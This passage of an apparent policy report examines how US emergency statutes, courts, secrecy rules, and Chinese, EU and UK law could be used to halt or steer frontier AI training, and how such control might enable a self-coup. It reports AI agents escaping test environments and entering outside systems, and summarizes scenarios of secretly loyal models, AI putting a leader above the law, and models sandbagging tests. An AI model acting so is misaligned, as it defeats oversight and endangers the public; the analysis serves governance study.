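If the government took over the facility instead, it would owe the owner just compensation, in an amount the president sets. An owner who considers the amount too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. For example, if the president valued the use of a data centre at $1 billion and the owner wanted $1.6 billion, the Treasury would pay $750 million and a court would decide how much more it owed. The usual fine for a company that disobeys is at most $5,000, which is too small to matter to an AI developer,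 but individuals, including executives, can go to prison for a year.

### How 34 senators can keep an emergency alive

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, using a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot make legally binding decisions this way, because the president must have a chance to veto them. Two years later, according to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

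Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the emergency in force. Thirty-four senators are about 6% of the 535 members of Congress. Absences lower the number needed, so if only 89 senators vote, 30 can block an override.

Recent votes show how far a majority can be from two-thirds.

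| Emergency and chamber | To end it | To keep it | Two-thirds of those voting | Votes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, House, 2019 | 248 | 181 | 286 | 38 |
| Southern border, Senate, 2019 | 53 | 36 | 60 | 7 |
| Brazil tariffs, Senate, October 2025 | 52 | 48 | 67 | 15 |
| Canada tariffs, House, February 2026 | 219 | 211 | 287 | 68 |

The Cato Institute reports the border votes, News From The States the Brazil vote, and Fortune (2026) the Canada vote. The first vote on a bill can also overstate support for overriding a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two domestic bills that had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote, because many Republicans changed sides.

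Getting a vote can be difficult. The Act requires each chamber to consider a vote within six months of the declaration and every six months after that. Once a member introduces a resolution, a committee has 15 days to report it and the chamber then has three days to vote. But either chamber can change these rules for itself, and Goitein reports that House leaders did so in 2025 to block votes on Trump's emergencies. The Canada vote took place only after some Republicans broke with Speaker Mike Johnson on a procedural motion.

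In *National Emergencies Act*, a briefing for Congress, Greene (2025) counted 16 resolutions up to February 2025 that sought to end an emergency. The only one to become law, Public Law 118–3 (2023), ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 and succeeded because President Biden signed it.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so from January their leaders will be able to hold floor votes on resolutions to end an emergency. Overriding a veto would still take many Republican votes. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, so a majority in either chamber could stop it by withholding approval. Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that committees in both chambers advanced the bill in late 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress. Thirty days would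 still be long enough to disrupt a training run, and under the current National Emergencies Act, ending an emergency does not undo what officials have already done.

### What the courts would allow

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave Truman that power. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

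Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has said about them. The last column below applies his categories to AI.

| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's claim | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest, because the president adds Congress's power to their own | Forbidding a sanctioned foreign company to rent American chips |
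| Stayed silent | Uncertain, and dependent on events | Briefly halting a domestic run during a cyberattack, without a statute |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | Weakest | Confiscating an American data centre although IEEPA limits confiscation to foreign enemies' property |

Declaring an emergency improves the president's position only if one of the statutes it unlocks covers the order. A court would also have to decide how much to read into Congress's silence about AI, and both sides could cite the many unpassed bills on the subject.

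In the most recent test of an emergency statute, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The statute allows the president to "regulate" imports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this word does not ordinarily include taxing, and that when Congress grants the power to tax, it does so separately and expressly.

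That ruling would be little help to a company facing a plain ban on a foreign transaction, because IEEPA contains the words "prevent" and "prohibit". The Court accepted that these words let a president sanction foreigners and control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. The ruling would be more useful to developers if the government charged them for permission to train, since a fee that raised revenue would look like another unauthorized tax.

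Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

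Judges are especially suspicious when officials claim a vast new power under an old statute. This suspicion, known as the major questions doctrine, would probably extend to a licensing system for all frontier training based on a sanctions law of 1977 or a radio law of 1934. An order against one company's run would be easier to defend as a limited response to a particular threat. The government would also stress national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, wrote in 2025 that the doctrine does not belong in that field. A developer's best hope might be to win over both groups from the tariff majority by arguing that the claimed power is too large and that the plain meaning of the statute does not include it.

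As with a priority order for chips, a favourable ruling might come too late. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. Trump announced his worldwide tariffs on 2 April 2025. The lower courts put their own rulings on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ended them 324 days after the announcement. That is more than three times the length of a 90-day training run.

### What the government can classify

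A declaration of emergency is public, but much of what follows can be secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also concern a subject on a set list, which includes technology related to national security, and an official must expect that disclosure would cause damage.

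A private developer's weights, code and training methods usually do not meet the ownership condition. Export rules may restrict where the company sends them, and employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, but the company can generally decide what to tell the public. However, a model trained under a Pentagon contract could be classified from the start, along with its data and test results. The government can also classify its own tests of a private model, and Trump's June order does so for the hacking threshold. A developer whose staff lacked clearance might then learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning why.

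Nuclear weapons information is subject to a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act makes data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons "restricted data" whoever produces it, so a private person's calculations can be secret from the moment they exist. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

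The Institute for Law & AI notes that a capable model might also work out restricted data from public sources. The Department of Energy could try to require a permit for any model likely to do this. Because the rule would depend on what a model might produce, it could cover a general-purpose system not built for nuclear work. The institute thinks such a requirement is somewhat unlikely without new legislation. A court might treat the permit as censorship in advance, and the government might struggle to prove that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the country.

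The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. If an agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and withdrew 40.

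Most orders concern inventions in which the government already has an interest, but some apply to people with no such connection. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 39 orders of the second kind among the 132 new orders in fiscal year 2017, and found that officials renew most existing orders every year. The criteria are also secret, according to the Federation's report for 2018.

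This law is a weak tool against AI developers because it applies only when someone files a patent application, and a company can instead keep a training technique as a trade secret. Even if a developer does apply, an order restricting disclosure does not necessarily stop it from training with the technique.

### Programmes that few legislators know about

Officials can restrict classified work further by placing it in a special access programme. Managers must then approve each person separately, even those with a Top Secret clearance. If the Pentagon ran its own frontier training project, such a programme would be the natural way to protect it.

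By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees before it starts such a programme and report on it every year. But the secretary can waive the normal report and inform only eight people, the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four committees and subcommittees that handle defence. A different rule lets the president limit notice of covert action abroad to another group of eight, the party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence committees. This rule would cover secretly using a model against a foreign country, but probably not training the model at home.

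A briefing for eight members leaves out 98.5% of Congress, and the eight may not understand what officials tell them. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned in a restricted briefing that the National Security Agency was intercepting communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not let a typist see the letter, and said that he was unable to evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer. Judging whether an AI model is safe enough to help build its successor would be at least as hard without expert help.

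Access can also depend on which party controls Congress. Gioino reports that Republicans shut the House Intelligence Committee out of closed-door interviews with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to lead the committee in January, said this might delay the truth but would not end the committee's inquiry. A new majority can demand records that the old one ignored, if it knows which ones to request.

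### How secrecy weakens the checks

Congress's strongest check on a president who has vetoed its resolution is its control over spending. A president cannot veto a refusal to spend, so a simple majority in one chamber can hold up funds for a project. Members can do this only if they know what they are paying for. During the Second World War, Congress provided about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, mostly through budget lines that disguised its purpose. The War Department told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, after construction was well under way, and the rest voted without knowing. A large AI project would be harder to hide because data centres are huge and use a lot of electricity, but members could not learn anything about the model, or who may use it, from seeing the building.

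In a lawsuit, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. The head of a department formally claims that disclosing the evidence would endanger national security. If the judge agrees, the evidence is excluded however much the other side needs it, and sometimes the whole case ends. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by three widows over the crash of a military aircraft carrying secret equipment. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report. The report, which became public decades later, contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about the secret equipment.

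Contractors can lose their defences in the same way. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had caused delays to a stealth aircraft by withholding information they needed. The courts could not examine that argument without exposing stealth technology, so the Supreme Court left both sides with what they had when the suit began. An AI developer accused of failing to deliver a safe classified model could lose its defence for the same reason.

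When Anthropic won in San Francisco, Judge Lin based her finding of retaliation partly on a Pentagon memorandum and an email. If the government had successfully claimed privilege over both, she would have had far less evidence of its motive. Anthropic would still have known about the penalty, but customers who lost computing time to a secret project might never learn whom to sue.

Journalists have more legal protection than their sources. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, but a person who leaks such a document can still face prosecution under the Espionage Act. In June 2026, lawyers could test the legal basis of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg had published it. If the department had classified the letter, anyone who passed it to a reporter would have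 risked prison.

Secrecy would also constrain employees who object. A researcher at a private company can resign and describe a safety problem in public, within the limits of contracts and trade-secret law, but one on a classified project accepts a lifelong duty of secrecy. The government can also withdraw a clearance, which usually ends the job, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an outside board could not review the substance of such decisions. Intelligence employees and contractors can lawfully take an urgent complaint to an inspector general and from there to Congress. But inspectors general work within the executive branch, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

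### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy about frontier AI is necessary, whoever controls it. A model's most valuable part is its weights, which are stored in files that can be copied. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once a foreign government or criminal group has a copy, nobody can recall it, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. Training methods can be even easier to steal, because a researcher may be able to explain an important technique in one conversation.

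Openness can also help people misuse a model that stays on its developer's servers. Publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it lets anyone use it. A test for biological weapons knowledge may have to contain some of that knowledge. These are good reasons to withhold details for a time, and private companies do so too, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's assessment.

Keeping a project secret from Congress does not guarantee that it stays secret from spies. While most members of Congress knew nothing about the atomic bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs was working on it at Los Alamos and passing its design to the Soviet Union. Each additional person with access adds some risk, but a few more cleared legislators and technical advisers would add little risk to a project that already employs thousands.

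Legislators and judges also need mostly different information from what a thief wants. To decide whether a president has abused an emergency power, they need to know who stopped or approved a training run, when, under which statute and why. The model's weights and working details can usually stay secret. The National Emergencies Act already partly separates the two kinds of information. A president must publish the declaration and name the statutes, but may send the orders themselves to Congress in confidence. The public could therefore know that an AI emergency existed without knowing which company had received an order.

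## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom direct AI developers

A US president who wanted to stop a training run would have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union (EU) has a law for general-purpose AI models, and China has rules for AI services that generate text and images, but both mainly control release. The United Kingdom has no AI statute, so its ministers would have to rely on powers over takeovers and emergencies.

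### China: registration and informal pressure

Since August 2023, a Chinese company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Officials can block a release by withholding registration. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not require permission for a training run.

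According to the Cairo Review, Chinese officials can also influence training through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies, allocation of computing power and instructions through party channels. China's latest five-year plan also provides for leasing computing capacity and for monitoring and allocating it nationally. A developer that relied on this capacity could lose access to it without a formal ban.

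In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, but ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The officials' advice had helped delay the model, though nobody wanted to stop it.

The state can also gain influence with a tiny shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

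### Why Beijing is likelier to steer than to seize

Beijing has so many ways to influence private developers that it has little need to own one. A takeover could drive away researchers, and The Cairo Review adds that the lab could lose its commercial customers and its freedom to experiment. A 2025 law on the private economy also reaffirmed official support for private companies.

The article names five developments that might change this calculation:

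- an indispensable lab resists official guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on firms whose incentives conflict with the state's;
- Chinese labs escape control by using foreign computing power or capital.

Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing and compel government access before resorting to confiscation. This forecast is based mainly on incentives, which recursive self-improvement could change. If AI models did most of the research, Beijing would have less reason to fear that a takeover would drive researchers away.

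A company in China has little chance of reversing an official decision. It can sue government agencies over many ordinary matters, but the courts operate under party leadership, and the Data Security Law makes decisions from national security reviews of data handling final. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted the $37 billion share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. Regulators cited changes in the rules, and no court examined whether they were punishing him. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic persuaded a federal judge that the Pentagon had retaliated against it.

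China's lack of contested elections removes another check. A US president who misuses control over AI risks being exposed by a successor from the other party. Chinese leaders need to worry only about rivals within their own party and about harming the labs they depend on. Voters in China have no lawful way to remove a leader, so abuse could go uncorrected even if everyone knew about it.

### The European Commission's power over models

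The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, and then request changes. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), those requests can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

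A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes further. It lets the European Commission require access to a model's weights and source code for an evaluation, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. For this it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on evidence that appears sufficient at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest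 that the Act protects.

The urgent power may be open to challenge. The regulation cites two articles of the AI Act as its legal basis, one on evaluations and one authorizing "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that a power to ban a model, even temporarily, is more than a procedural arrangement, and that only the EU's legislature could have granted it.

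The EU gives developers much better legal protection than China does. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But under the EU treaties, suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so a model could stay off the market during the case unless the judges agree to a suspension.

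### Enforcement since August

The European Commission has not yet publicly restricted or withdrawn a frontier model. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organizations. On 11 September, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin,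 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office may struggle to use its powers fully. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that one study recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

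### Whether EU law covers successor training

The two incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told Constantin's publication that the Act's research exemption leaves the Commission without authority over testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, quotes the provision, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company markets a model or puts it into service. Under that wording, the Commission could not forbid a new training run simply because it expected the result to be dangerous.

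A finished model that helps to train its successor is a harder case. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that using a model inside the company can count as putting it into service, even if no customer sees it. But the Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer could claim that exemption for a model used only to design the next one. The Act's reach is also limited geographically, because its definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's "own use in the Union", and most frontier training takes place elsewhere.

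The Commission has more influence over companies that signed its Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories promise to continue developing a covered model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Act requires developers to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission may therefore learn of a dangerous training run early but have to rely on the developer's promise to stop it.

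### The United Kingdom's older laws

British ministers have no general power to approve AI models, but the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a cabinet minister review acquisitions that could threaten national security. Investors must get approval before taking more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work. The minister can block a deal, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. The Act also covers acquisitions of assets, including source code and algorithms. In July 2022, the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

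The Act applies only when there is a deal of some kind, so the minister could not review a model that a company trained with its own staff, code and chips. If the company needed another firm's weights or data centre, the minister could review that transaction and perhaps impose conditions on the training run. The Act does not cover deals from before November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to reopen Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI lab DeepMind.

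Courts can review these decisions, though slowly. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, to sell a regional broadband business. LetterOne sued, and in November 2024 the High Court ruled for the government, giving ministers considerable latitude on national security.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is far more powerful. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the cabinet can have the King issue emergency regulations. Senior ministers can issue them directly if waiting for the King would be too dangerous. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property without compensation, so they could close a data centre or stop a training run.

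Ministers must show that the measures are urgent and proportionate, and that they are necessary because existing law may be inadequate. The regulations expire seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, although ministers can issue new ones. Courts can strike them down. No government is known to have used this power, and ministers used other laws during the COVID-19 pandemic.

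On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always control AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Until Parliament passes a bill, ministers will have no ordinary power to halt a dangerous run, and developers no published criteria to follow.

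### How much outside review reduces the danger

The table compares the three systems.

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Cyberspace Administration and party leaders | The European Commission | A minister for acquisitions; the cabinet in an emergency |
| Power over release | Withholding registration | Urgent bans, or requests backed by fines | Emergency regulations |
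| Power over training | Informal pressure, including through chips | Doubtful before a model is in use | Emergency regulations, or conditions on a related deal |
| Who can reverse a decision | Mainly the party itself | EU courts | Courts and, for emergency regulations, either House of Parliament |
| Use on frontier AI | Routine registration and reported pressure over chips | Information requests | No known order stopping a model or training run |

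Outside review makes executive power less dangerous, but it works best when a decision expires unless the reviewer approves it. British emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, whereas a US emergency continues unless Congress can override a veto. A lawsuit like LetterOne's would take too long to be much help to a developer whose training run lasts 90 days.

The British safeguard also depends on who controls Parliament. Prime ministers usually have a majority in the House of Commons, and the unelected House of Lords would hesitate to defy the Commons in a crisis. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a government that lost in court could try to change the law. Parliament can legislate quickly in an emergency, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week.

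An executive's power over AI is a poor guide to the danger of its leader staying in office unlawfully. The European Commission has much broader express powers over models than British ministers do, but it has no army or police force, and the European Parliament can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. A British prime minister commands the armed forces and intelligence services, so the same authority over AI would be more dangerous in a prime minister's hands than in the Commission's.

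### Dependence on Washington

European and British officials can refuse a model, but they cannot make a foreign developer or its government supply one. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied governments and companies lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. American policy can also change quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export rules that favoured 18 close allies, but the Trump administration cancelled them in May, before their main obligations took effect.

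A similar order could disrupt AI research in London, because Google DeepMind might need a US licence to send controlled weights to its British researchers.

Building an independent alternative is expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows between two and three and a half times a year. At those rates, a programme that costs £1 billion today would need between £8 billion and £43 billion a year within three years. They still expect more countries to try. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS, even though they were allies.

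A cheaper option is to download models with openly available weights. No foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers. In a British and American test in July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. But having a copy of today's model doesn't guarantee access to later ones. The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing them, just as the American government could withhold American models.

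The EU has some bargaining power because developers want European customers. However, if the Commission withdrew a model from the EU market, European users would lose it, while the developer could keep using it in the United States to train a successor. A British AI bill would have the same weakness. The Manchester Compact could cover training abroad, but only if the US and Chinese governments agreed to restrain their own developers.

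## How control of successor training could keep an executive in power

The power the US government used to cut Europe off from a model in June 2026 could also let a president deny a model to political opponents at home. A leader who holds office lawfully and then seizes unlawful power commits a self-coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could make a self-coup easier. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. No model could do all this when the paper came out in April 2025. Models have improved quickly at hacking since then, but the theory is still mostly about future systems.

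### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can stall, refuse or change sides. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after 1945.

Two self-coups show how much the outcome depends on the army. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the constitution. The army supported him, and he stayed in office for another eight years. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after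 declaring it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side that the others will join. Plotters therefore take over a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers believe it and side with the plotters. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the rest object, because the objectors cannot safely find out how many others agree with them.

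AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers.
2. The government replaces many of these people with AI, because it wants to save money or keep up with foreign militaries.
3. The leader arranges for the AI to put the leader's orders ahead of the law, either openly or in secret.
4. The leader orders something that human staff would probably have refused to do, such as arresting legislators, and the AI does it.
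5. Citizens strike or stop cooperating, but the AI also does the strikers' work.

The fifth step would be new. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society had turned against it. A regime with enough AI workers could survive without society's cooperation.

A leader could use AI to stay in power even before robot soldiers exist. Forethought points out that governments rarely use their legal powers to the full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every prominent opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by supporters. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would also depend less on ordinary taxpayers, much as some oil-rich governments do, and would have less reason to keep them prosperous.

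### How often leaders try

Counts of coups depend heavily on the definition. Forethought's figure of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who found 457 attempts, 227 of which succeeded for at least a week. They counted only attempts by soldiers or other elites to unseat the sitting executive, so their data leave out presidents who shut down a legislature to stay in power.

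John Chin, Joseph Wright and David Carter counted self-coups separately and found 148 attempts between 1946 and 2020. Of these, 38 were in democracies, or about one every two years. If the world had 50 democracies in an average year, the chance of an attempt in any one of them was about 1% a year. The risk in a rich, long-established democracy was probably much lower, but not zero. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois classifies the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted self-coup. Its definition of a coup includes attempts to displace the authority of another branch of government.

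Elected leaders more often entrench themselves gradually. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this executive aggrandizement, in which a leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, usually by legal means such as new laws and court appointments. Davidson's interview gives Hungary as a recent example and Venezuela as a case where the process is complete. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

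V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, reported in 2025 that 45 countries were becoming substantially more autocratic. Of these, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and 18 of the 27 no longer were. These figures cannot be added to the coup counts, because one decline can last for years and involve several leaders. Still, the gradual route seems to deserve at least as much attention as robot soldiers, because leaders already use it successfully without advanced AI.

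### What authority over training adds

A leader could misuse a finished model even with no say in how developers train the next one. Authority over that training would also let the leader influence what the next model refuses to do, who may inspect it, and whether anyone else has a model as good.

The most visible danger is AI that obeys one person ahead of the law. In a Forethought scenario, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the leader without specifying which comes first. An office that approved training could require the leader's orders to come first and call this a safety measure, since a machine that can refuse its operators' orders is harder to control. The D.C. Circuit has already accepted Claude's trained refusals as a reason to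 exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work. Those refusals did not concern a coup, but a model that never refuses an official will also help an official who breaks the law.

Hidden loyalties, where a model appears to serve everyone but secretly advances one person's interests, are harder to arrange. In Forethought's account, the head of an AI project first replaces the human researchers with obedient AI, then tells it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model does the same to its successor, and a later generation designs military systems. When the armed forces test those systems, the AI designing them may already be working to make them pass.

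Forethought thinks company leaders are the people most likely to tamper with a successor's training, because they control it. A president would need a government project or a cooperative company. With authority over approvals, the president could favour a developer that let officials take part in training, and could keep independent inspectors away. Official secrecy would make the tampering harder to expose.

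The third danger is that only a few people have access to the best AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a model that matched a human worker, assuming the model needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. Even far fewer copies would give their owner an enormous advantage over a court or an opposition party that had none.

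An approval office could create that advantage by holding other developers back or by choosing who gets a new model early. In Forethought's illustration of what might follow, a president moves all frontier AI into one agency, citing national security, and keeps the best models for personal use. The AI plans election campaigns, monitors citizens and finds grounds to prosecute opponents. It then carries out a cyberattack that the government blames on a foreign country, giving the president an excuse to invoke emergency powers. Eventually nobody is strong enough to stop the president from dissolving the legislature.

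The dangers also reinforce one another. An opposition party might demand the same model as the president, but a model secretly loyal to the president could give the party bad advice. It could also deliberately do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimated the president's AI.

### A 90-day head start

Suppose the approval office makes every rival stop work for 90 days while its own project continues. Both sides start level, and research efficiency doubles every three months, as the efficiency of Anthropic's models at choosing experiments has done since December 2025. The project's advantage would then be:

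advantage = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)

One hold gives the favoured project a twofold advantage, and two holds give it a fourfold advantage. It could then reach the same research result with a quarter of the experimental computing.

The result changes considerably under other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Advantage after one hold | After two holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
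| Rivals continue at half speed | 1.4 | 2 |
| Efficiency doubles every 14.6 months | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| The favoured project starts six months behind | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row uses the rate at which the quality of the final results improved in the same tests. If that rate is the better guide to the whole research process, two holds would give the favoured project an advantage of only a third. The fourth row may be the most realistic for a new government project. Such a project would need two holds just to catch up, so a president who wanted a quick lead would do better to favour a company already at the frontier.

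A rival with four times as many chips could also cancel the advantage from two holds by running four times as many experiments. Rivals could catch up faster by hiring the project's researchers or learning its methods. But if the favoured project used its better models to speed up its research, so that efficiency doubled every six weeks during the second hold, its advantage would reach eightfold.

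Nobody has yet imposed a complete hold of this kind. The June export order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic still had its older models. *Leviathan Waking* mentions reports that the company also had to suspend internal use of the restricted models, because its foreign employees might have used them. Even if all its research had stopped, 18 days at the three-month rate would have given competitors an advantage of a factor of about 1.15.

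The financial damage from a hold can outlast the hold. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors match the model. A company that lost 90 of those days would have less money for its next training run and might then lose its advantage in chips.

The calculation leaves out how a research lead becomes political power. Choosing experiments four times as efficiently doesn't produce four times as many votes, drones or loyal officials. The leader would still have to turn better research into a better model and put that model to work in government or the military before rivals recovered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to seize sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. A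 lead of only a few months may be too short for that.

### Whether a seized laboratory could run without its staff

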